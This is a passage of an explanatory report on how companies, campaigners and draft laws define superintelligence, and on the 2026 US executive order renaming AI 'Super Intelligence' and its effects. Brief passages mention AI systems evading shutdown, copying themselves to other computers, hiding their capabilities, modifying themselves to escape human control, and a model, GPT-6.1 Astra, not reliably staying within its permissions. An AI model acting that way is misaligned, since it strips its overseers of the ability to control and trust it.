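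Suleyman's definition of humanist superintelligence has the same weakness as Bostrom's old definition, which included "general wisdom". A machine that stopped serving people would no longer meet Suleyman's definition, but that would not make it any less dangerous.

### What the campaigners want to stop

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes its target as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, and the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill on data centres, quotes their demand for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development "will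 be done safely and controllably". A controllable system could still meet this definition of superintelligence, but people might then be allowed to build it.

"All humans" could mean each human separately or everyone together. Suppose 50 mathematicians can each solve two of a hundred problems, and no two of them solve the same one. A machine that solves ten of the problems beats each mathematician but not the group, which solves all hundred.

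Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), chose the first meaning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They treat intelligence as two abilities, predicting what will happen and steering events towards an outcome. They define a superintelligence as something much more capable than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem that leaves room for improvement. This condition excludes games such as noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly.

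Their definition does not specify what aims the machine will pursue. The title's conclusion rests on further arguments, mainly that current training methods give developers no reliable way to choose those aims.

| Document | Comparison group | Breadth | Margin | Judgement, values or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | AGI, which already outperforms humans | Most paid work, for AGI | "Dramatically" beyond AGI | Control is an unsolved problem |
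| Google DeepMind, 2023 | Every human | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Any | Includes knowing when to ask for help |
| Meta, 2025 | Humans in general | "Every way" | None given | Each user directs the machine |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Humans, or experts in a field | Often one field | None given | Must always serve people |
| Statement, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant | Safety and control are conditions for lifting a ban |
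| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Any human | Almost all prediction and steering | Much more capable | Aims left open |

### Definitions in draft laws

MIRI has also drafted an international treaty, which defines artificial superintelligence as AI with cognitive performance so far above the human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition compares the machine with humanity as a whole, because people would presumably resist and the machine would have to beat all of them at once.

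Inspectors couldn't confirm by observation that a machine met this definition, so the draft relies on computing limits, which they can check by counting chips and hours. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Because inspectors can't know a developer's intentions, the parties are to assume that any developer who breaks the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This rule would also apply to a company that only wanted to build a better translation program.

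In the United States, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, combined a threshold with a definition. The bill dates from 29 September 2025, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would require developers of "advanced" systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over material such as code and training data. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, a system is advanced if its training uses more than 10^26 operations, though the department could replace this threshold with another definition if Congress agreed.

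The bill separately defines superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods, can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that get round human control. A system must meet all of these conditions. Hawley and Blumenthal want the department to study how likely such a system is and give Congress options for preventing or managing it, but they would not ban it outright.

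Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban, and their definition changed within three weeks. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026, before the full text was out, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A press release from Sanders's office on the same date, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence".

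Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. Their release, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, now defined superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or one with the capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. The earlier wording would arguably have covered a chatbot that writes, translates and programs about as well as an ordinary adult. The later one is narrower, though some of the press widened it again. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports only that the system "exceeds human cognitive ability".

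A system that meets either half of the definition would be banned. This includes a harmless system that is better than people at most things, and a specialized one that is poor at most things but could design a plague and spread it.

The bill also uses a computing threshold, but for a different purpose. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop immediately and stay paused until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. The ban on superintelligence would remain after the pause ended. The bills are S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). After Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the same ban, but both bills were still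 in committee.

### Banning something that nobody has seen

A ban on superintelligence has to work before a superintelligence exists, because a court order might not stop one afterwards. But the definition describes what the finished system can do, which a developer may not know until it is finished. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that the developer was certain of the result, though the developer would still need to know what result was forbidden.

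"Exceeds human cognitive performance" could mean beating the average adult or the best specialist in each subject. Most adults can't prove a theorem or translate Finnish, so a present-day model may well beat the average adult in most written subjects. It is much harder to show that it beats the best specialist in each. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* reports a related objection from Caleb Max, who heads a business-friendly AI lobby group. He argued that some executives could say their systems had already crossed the bill's threshold, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice.

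Counting domains is no easier. Suppose a machine beats people at algebra, geometry, number theory and programming, but not at nursing, teaching or negotiation. It wins in four of seven domains, a majority. But if a judge counts the three branches of mathematics as one domain, it wins in only two of five and is legal.

A critic in Persuasion goes further and argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue, and can't be measured. He notes that a machine can pass the bar exam without being fit to practise law. That is a fair criticism of exams, but it doesn't show that we can't measure whether a machine is better than people at breaking into computers or designing viruses, and the bill's second test depends on abilities of that kind.

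ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, praised the drafters for defining superintelligence by its capacity to overpower the federal government. According to TRT Haber, the group likes this definition because legislators don't have to predict how such a machine would work. The definition also avoids arguments about which humans to compare the machine with and what counts as a domain. But regulators could test only parts of it, such as whether a system can evade shutdown or copy itself to another computer, and would have to guess whether those abilities together are enough to overpower a government. A system that fails such a test may still be able to pass with the right instructions, or may be hiding what it can do.

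Computing thresholds are attractive because a developer can calculate the answer before training begins. A common estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. This would be illegal under MIRI's draft treaty, just escape the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, and fall far below the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need just over 10^25, and the pause would apply.

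A model can exceed a computing limit without being a superintelligence. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, and none was a superintelligence. A fixed limit also misses increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance was falling to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or give a model more computing while it works on a question, and the formula counts neither.

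The bill's supporters often compare superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can monitor uranium and plutonium because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without one or the other, and physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, but nobody knows how many a superintelligence would need.

Sanders and Casar therefore also target abilities that might lead to superintelligence. An adviser who helped draft the bill told reporters that it aimed to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Casar emphasised the same point in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Targeting these abilities is probably the most workable part of the proposal, because regulators can observe them while they are still weak. But regulators would need to decide how much help with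 AI research counts. A model that finds a bug in a training program speeds up that research a little, and a ban on that would cover most programming assistants.

### Does GPT-6 Astra qualify?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a test case for these definitions. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, using a set of problems that Epoch had corrected in June 2026. Specialists in different branches of mathematics wrote the problems, and probably no living mathematician could do nearly as well without help. But Epoch can only mark a problem automatically if it has the answer, so mathematicians as a group had already solved the whole set. The score is good evidence that Astra beats any one person at this kind of problem, but it can't show that Astra beats mathematicians as a group.

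ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, and human testers can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of the game.

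The standard score is fairer for comparing models, and the foundation treats it that way. Legislators writing a law against dangerous AI *systems* would have more reason to use the 99.9% score, because a buyer gets the model and the software together. Astra is clearly worse than people at learning new games on the standard score, and about level with them on the 99.9% score. Neither score can show that Astra is much better than people, because people can already solve every game.

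| Definition | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September | Arguably, since matching people across a broad range is enough |
| Sanders–Casar bill, if "human" means an average adult | Possibly, depending on which domains count |
| Sanders–Casar bill, if "human" means the best specialist | Not shown |
| Google DeepMind's top level | Not shown, since two tests don't cover a wide range of tasks |
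| OpenAI, 2023 | No, unless it is already far beyond AGI |
| Statement on Superintelligence; Yudkowsky and Soares | No, since nobody has shown a large lead in nearly everything |
| MIRI's draft treaty | No evidence that it could destroy humanity |

Astra's mathematics may be good enough for a superintelligence in one field under Suleyman's definition, but a few high scores can't show that a system will always serve people, which the definition also requires. OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its permissions.

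The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, let alone anything beyond it. An executive order of 29 September 2026 makes "Super Intelligence" the United States government's name for all AI, including Astra, so a system doesn't have to pass any test to be called that. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, so the new name wouldn't by itself bring a system under a ban.

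### Companies, churches and voters as superintelligences

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks the people writing these definitions are all looking for superintelligence in the wrong place. In a talk at Harvard, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he argued that it has existed for thousands of years. Corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, he said, all have capabilities that "humans do not have on their own". One of his examples is Kaizen, the Japanese method of continuous improvement, in which factory workers get carefully chosen information about the whole production process. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, but this information lets each of them improve one step.

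Weyl's standard is much lower than the others here. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone, but few would call them superintelligent. Bostrom's collective superintelligence has to far outperform anything that exists now across many general domains, which no carmaker does. OpenAI forecasts a machine as productive as a large corporation, but by Weyl's standard thousands of superintelligences like that already exist.

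His view still helps to counter the idea that a superintelligence would be a single authority everyone ought to follow. If superior capability were enough to confer authority, the violinist would have to obey Toyota, the Catholic Church and the Swiss electorate, which would probably disagree about how she should spend her last two years. In practice, people give each institution authority over particular matters for particular reasons. Swiss voters can change Swiss law because the constitution lets them, even when a panel of economists would have chosen better.

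Highly capable companies have poisoned rivers, and democracies have voted for disastrous wars. If such institutions count as superintelligences, then superintelligence doesn't guarantee good judgement.

The comparison is weaker as reassurance, because a company needs its employees, who can argue, leak documents or leave, and a government needs officials who will carry out its orders. A machine that did the work of a corporation by itself wouldn't have that check. Weyl similarly warns that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because they then lack the feedback that keeps them stable. Wiener's bottle factory had the same problem. Weyl wants engineers to build AI that connects people and helps them understand one another, and cites Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows people where groups with opposing views agree.

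### What voters say about building it

In late September 2026 the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered American voters about superintelligent AI. The survey described it as "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including strategy, persuasion and scientific research. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

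With a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so opposition was probably a majority view. The wording may have raised it a little, because strategy and persuasion are things a rival might use against you. A definition that mentioned curing diseases might have drawn less opposition. The question was also about companies, so some of the 58% may have objected to the builders more than to the machine, and might accept it from a public laboratory.

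The definition doesn't mention values or control, so respondents had to supply their own expectations. Most evidently didn't think a machine smarter than humans at nearly everything would stay obedient. They may not have expected it to have bad judgement, since someone could believe that a wise machine would escape human control and that this would be good.

An earlier poll offered people more choices. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who would accept it on those conditions, much as the signatories of the institute's own statement would, with people who want the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose, so it doesn't measure support for their bill. Bryson Gillette's 58% doesn't either, since people can dislike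 a project without wanting to imprison those who work on it.

Voters answered Bryson Gillette's poll in the same weeks that President Trump announced the new name for AI. A pollster who repeats the question will have to make sure people don't think it is about the chatbot on their phones.

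## The United States renames artificial intelligence, September–December 2026

President Donald Trump had disliked the word "artificial" for more than a year before he ordered the government to stop using it. At an AI summit in July 2025 he said, "I don't like the name 'artificial' anything", according to The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*. Later that year he suggested "supreme intelligence" but left the decision to industry leaders, according to Gândul's *Trump vrea să schimbe termenul de „inteligență artificială”. Ce variante oferă*.

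### Two polls and an objection about God

On Saturday 19 September 2026, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose a new name for artificial intelligence from "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". He wrote that any of them would be "a far more elegant and accurate description". Yeni Şafak's *Trump opens poll proposing new name for artificial intelligence* adds that he had dismissed safety concerns about the technology as a "hoax" earlier that week.

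The next day he dropped "Supreme Intelligence" and started a new vote between the other two. He said the name was losing badly, "probably because of its relationship to the Supreme Court", which had ruled against some of his plans. Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026) says instead that he dropped it because some of his religious supporters had protested that "God is the only Supreme Intelligence". Raw Story is a left-leaning site that is hostile to Trump, and it doesn't estimate how many people objected. Hindustan Times' *‘Superior’ or ‘Extreme Intelligence’?* gives only Trump's explanation. Some people probably objected on religious grounds, but nobody has shown that the objection was common or that it changed Trump's mind.

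Both explanations involve an authority that nobody can overrule. The Supreme Court has the last word on American law even when a lower judge knows more about the subject. Only one being can be supreme, so a believer who gives that rank to God can't also give it to a machine. She could still call a machine superior to human beings, as she might call an angel. The word "extreme" doesn't suggest any rank.

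The people who objected seem to have understood the name as a claim about rank, which they rejected. This is slight evidence against the fear that a grand enough name would make people obey a machine, because someone who already recognises a supreme authority may see the machine as a rival. People who recognise no such authority might react differently. The word Trump finally chose has religious origins too, since the first known use of "Superintelligence" referred to God, but a century of everyday words like "supermarket" and "superhero" may have weakened that meaning.

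"Super Intelligence" wasn't an option in either poll, and Știrile ProTV's *Trump a anunțat că SUA va redenumi oficial inteligența artificială* notes its absence from the first. About an hour into the second, "Superior Intelligence" had a slim lead. But the news agency AFP, in a report carried in HotNews' *De ce vrea de fapt Trump să se spună „super inteligență”*, says "Super Intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" on Truth Social. AFP may have confused the names or meant a later vote.

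### The UN speech and the executive order

Trump announced the new name to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. He said all United States documents would use it from then on, and he hoped other countries' documents would too. He complained that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used the new name at the Security Council the next day.

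On 29 September, hours after hosting nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Hindustan Times printed in full. The order's main argument is that today's most advanced systems far exceed what people had in mind when they first used the term "artificial intelligence" seventy years ago. Trump argues that these systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. They also amplify human ingenuity in science, medicine and nearly everything else, he says, so the government's vocabulary should reflect their "transformative capabilities" and the "limitless opportunities" they create.

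These are claims about capability and promise. The order doesn't attribute wisdom to the machines or tell anyone to follow their advice.

Trump's complaint about "artificial" is partly fair. The word can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, and someone could think that artificial intelligence is fake too. But it can also mean only that people made something, as in artificial light, which is real light. In that sense, it fits every system the order covers. "Super" describes how good a system is, so it fits a model that solves research problems in mathematics much better than it fits the software that guesses the next word in a text message.

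Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Under the order, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents, and private companies and the public can still say "AI".

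### How a spam filter became Super Intelligence

The order defines Super Intelligence as anything that meets the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that, given objectives by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment.

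An ordinary spam filter can meet this definition. Suppose half of an office's incoming email is junk, and the word "prize" appears in 20% of the junk messages but only 1% of the others. A filter that has learned these figures from old emails can calculate the probability that a new message containing "prize" is junk:

(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 95%

It then moves the message to the junk folder. Each part of the definition applies:

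| Part of the definition | What the spam filter does |
|---|---|
| Machine-based system | Runs on the office's mail server |
| Human-defined objective | Keeps junk out of the inbox, because someone set it that task |
| Prediction | Puts the probability of junk at 95% |
| Decision that influences a virtual environment | Moves the message to another folder |

The statute also describes such systems as taking in information about their surroundings, turning it into a model by automated analysis, and using the model to work out options. A spam filter that learns from messages people have marked as junk does this in a simple way, but one that only blocks addresses on a list might not qualify.

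The definition sets no minimum standard of performance, so an email filter that threw away half of the office's genuine messages would still be Super Intelligence, the same category as GPT-6 Astra. A definition this broad can be useful in a law about buying or testing software, because simple programs can do harm too. The confusion comes from the name, which researchers use for the most extreme system the category could include.

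An official whose agency had only a spam filter could truthfully say it had used Super Intelligence for years. A listener who knew the usual meaning might think the agency had a machine more intelligent than any human. Only the capitals and the space distinguish the government's term from the ordinary one, so the two sound the same in speech. The Sanders–Casar bill, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* summarises, would ban superintelligence in something close to the usual sense.

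### Sixty days to write a new definition

The order treats the borrowed definition as temporary. It gave Kratsios, the president's science and technology assistant, 60 days to send Trump a draft law defining Super Intelligence in a way that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1", the passage about amplifying human ingenuity. He also had to assess whether the new definition should change or replace the old one, propose matching amendments to other laws, and recommend any further action by the president or agencies.

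Kratsios had until 28 November to give Trump the proposal, but he did not have to publish it. By early December neither man appeared to have published a proposal, and it was unclear whether Kratsios had submitted one.

If he kept the definition broad, it would still include spam filters, which don't have the capabilities that section 1 describes. If he narrowed it to systems that greatly extend what people can do in science or medicine, someone would have to decide which systems qualified. Agencies would also need a new name for the systems that didn't qualify, because Trump had told them not to use "artificial intelligence".

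Trump can change the definition for his own order, but only Congress can change it in the statute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November. Many of them want more oversight of AI companies, so they have little reason to pass a definition that Trump wrote to celebrate the technology.

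Until the law changes, organisations that deal with several governments will have to use two names for the same thing. Mondaq warns that federal language may diverge from state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. A firm might describe a product as SI in a federal bid and AI in a state one, and its lawyers would have to check that both documents covered the same product.

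### Who uses the new name

Some parts of the government adopted the name quickly. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, held a roundtable on machine-understandable data "in the age of super intelligence". Newsroom America filed its story on the event, *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026), under "Artificial Intelligence".

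Usage was less consistent when people spoke. During several hours of panel discussions at the Federal Reserve, participants said "AI" 141 times and "SI" or "super intelligence" 25 times. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* gives these figures and cites a *Washington Post* analysis, which found that only about one in 12 of Republican politicians' posts about AI since the order had used the new terminology. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, still said "AI" on a recent podcast.

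Few company heads are on record as having switched terms. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). AFP noticed the new term in press releases from Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta. Zuckerberg had less to change than most, because he had been promising users a "personal superintelligence" since 2025. But he meant something Meta hoped to build, while the order applies the word to existing software.

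On the day of the order, six company heads also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. Signing it doesn't show that they use that term in their own work.

### Whether the new name will reassure people

Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image. In an earlier Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. In a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, the White House argued that "Super Intelligence" conveys the true capabilities of systems that help Americans do what was previously impossible.

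The best argument for the name is that people who hear "artificial" may underestimate what these systems can do. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a toy might not believe it can find a serious flaw in a bank's software. That argument would support greater caution as well as greater enthusiasm. At a rally in Arizona in October, Trump said that people needed to keep an eye on the technology because it might become too "super", according to *Трамп высказался об использовании термина «сверхинтеллект»*, a report in the Kazakh newspaper Kazpravda.kz.

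Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the White House has chosen badly. He told AFP that if people find "artificial" frightening, "super" seems even more worrying. He believes officials are genuinely concerned that public reluctance could hold back economic growth and slow the country's progress relative to China, but he doubts a new name will change public opinion. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, told AFP that the old name suggests imitating human intelligence, while the new one suggests surpassing it.

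Harry Enten, CNN's chief data analyst, cited some evidence for this worry. In a September poll for CNN, 88% of Americans said they were concerned about AI becoming smarter than humans, The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* reports. The new name could make people more anxious if it reminds them of that possibility, but the poll didn't test whether calling machines "super" would change anyone's feelings.

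Enten also found that in all 50 states, people had searched Google for "artificial intelligence" more often than "super intelligence" over the previous month. This is good evidence that the new name hadn't caught on, but not much evidence about trust, because people usually search for words they already know, whether or not they like what the words describe.

Researchers used "artificial intelligence" for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 because it was abstract enough to cover mathematicians, psychologists and engineers who wanted to teach computers to think. Some scientists disliked the name from the start, but by 1969 the economist Herbert Simon had concluded that it was probably here to stay. Kline thinks it became popular only when people shortened it to "AI". The abbreviation also lets people talk about the field without thinking about "artificial", the word Trump objects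 to.

### Plans to make the term compulsory

Trump became more insistent as people ignored the change. On 8 October, he posted that the White House considered people "THE ENEMY!" if they used "Artificial Intelligence" instead of the new term. He didn't explain what would happen to them. Vedomosti's *Трамп поручил сделать термин «сверхинтеллект» обязательным* (2026) gives the date, and Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reproduces the post.

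On 28 November, the day Kratsios's deadline expired, Trump criticised the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for saying "artificial" on her programme. He announced that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the SEC, would "soon be making that term mandatory". Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details.

The SEC oversees what public companies tell investors, so it would be an odd body to correct a television presenter. The Straits Times, which carried a Bloomberg report, describes several ways in which it could put pressure on companies:

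- The commission could define the term and warn companies that using a similar one might mislead investors.
- SEC staff could issue guidance, look for the old term in company filings and ask why it was still there.
- The commission could make a binding rule, but it would probably have to go through formal rulemaking and weigh the costs to companies against the benefits.

Any of these might lead to a lawsuit, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to tell people what to say. An SEC rule could also undermine the commission's usual efforts to stop companies from misleading investors. In 2024 the commission fined two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. If it required a company to call its spam filter Super Intelligence, investors who knew the ordinary meaning might think the company owned something far more valuable.

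Critics of the plan came from both parties. In IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, Billy Binion, a reporter for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, compares the plan to the language policing that people often criticise progressives for. The former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger said he would "immediately disregard" anything said by someone who backed the term. Mike Nellis, a Democratic strategist, complained that Trump was worrying about this while most people couldn't afford their rent.

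Trump has practical authority over what agencies write, so officials may have a duty to use the name even if they think it's a poor one. But his order isn't evidence that the systems are superintelligent. An official can follow the instruction to write "SI" on a form and still believe that the software behind the form makes foolish mistakes.

### The Census Bureau's "do not know" answers

A government survey gives the clearest sign that the name might confuse people. Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses about their operations, including whether they have used AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of them used AI from December 2025 to May 2026.

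The questionnaire now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI". The note tells respondents what the question means, though it sits awkwardly with the order's instruction not to acknowledge the old terms. IBTimes UK gives the following results for businesses with employees:

| Used it in any business function? | Previous survey | 19 October–1 November | Change in percentage points |
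|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% | −0.4 |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% | −3.9 |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% | +4.3 |

Among businesses that answered yes or no, the share answering yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, although the share of all respondents answering yes fell slightly. Neither share is necessarily the better estimate of how many businesses use AI, because the firms that don't know may differ from the rest. Reported use of a technology can fall when fewer people understand the question, even if nobody has stopped using it.

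The new name could plausibly explain the rise. A shop manager who would say she doesn't use AI might hesitate over "Super Intelligence", wondering whether it includes her accounting software or spam filter. Chance probably doesn't explain the rise, because even if only 10,000 firms had answered each time, random variation would seldom move the figure by more than about one point.

Other explanations are possible. Each survey goes to 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses, and any one business takes part only every twelve weeks, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The two columns therefore describe different firms. The second group may have happened to include more managers who don't know what software their employees use. News about AI, or some other change to the questionnaire, could also have affected the answers.

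The wording may not have changed between these two surveys. An analysis by the AI Observatory, cited by IBTimes UK, found no date for the new wording in the bureau's files and no statement on whether results before and after it are comparable. If the earlier group had already seen the new name, the name can't by itself explain the difference. The bureau calls the survey experimental and has not publicly explained the rise.

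Comparing each group's answers with its own from twelve weeks earlier would help, because many of the same firms would appear in both. If "do not know" rose by about four points in all six groups when each first saw the new wording, the name would be a much more likely cause. If the "do not know" share in the next group returned to 9.6%, differences between the firms would be a better explanation.

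A randomised experiment would settle the matter more directly. The bureau could send the old wording to half the firms in one survey and the new wording to the other half. Since only chance would decide which wording a firm received, a large difference in "do not know" answers would show the effect of the wording. Trump's order may prevent the bureau from using the old wording, but a university or private pollster could run the same test.

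### Testing whether the name changes trust

Even a perfect version of that experiment would measure confusion, not trust. A manager can be unsure whether her firm uses Super Intelligence and still believe everything her chatbot tells her. Earlier experiments on terminology didn't cover the new name, so someone would have to test its effect on trust separately.

The researchers should start by asking people what they think the name means. Pew Research Center's *What We Learned From a Survey Experiment About Global 'Superpowers'* (2026) describes how Pew did this for the word "superpower". Pew asked 12 American adults whether the world had one superpower, two, or at least three, and a couple of them thought the question was about supernatural abilities. Pew then wrote a new question about which countries are superpowers, added a definition of the word, and tested two versions in a national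 survey. Similar interviews might show that some people hear "Super Intelligence" as a brand, some as a machine cleverer than any human, and some as a joke about Trump.

The main experiment could imitate America.gov, a website that Trump launched on the day he signed the order. Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok answer people's plain-language questions there about government services. Participants might ask when they must renew a passport or enrol in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Everyone would get the same answers, half of them wrong, but some participants would see the old name and others the new one.

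Suppose people who see the old name follow 7 out of 10 right answers and 4 out of 10 wrong ones. They make 13 good choices out of 20, since they follow 7 right answers and reject 6 wrong ones. The new name could have several effects:

| Possible effect of the new name | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Good choices out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 13 |
| People trust every answer more | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 13 |
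| People trust every answer less | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 13 |
| People judge the answers better | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 15 |

A survey with the single question "Do you trust this system?" might show a large change in the second and third rows, even though people's choices would be no better or worse than before. The benefit of extra trust would depend on the website's accuracy. If it answered 18 of 20 questions correctly, the more trusting group would make 15.4 good choices on average, compared with 13.8 for people who saw the old name. If most of its answers were wrong, the extra trust would do harm.

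The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points if each person answered one question, and fewer if each answered several. They would also need to separate the effect of the name's meaning from the effect of people's feelings about Trump. Kinzinger's reaction suggests that some Americans would reject an answer because the label reminded them of the president, while some of Trump's supporters might accept it for the same reason. Repeating the experiment in a country where few people had heard of the order would show the effect of the word itself more clearly.
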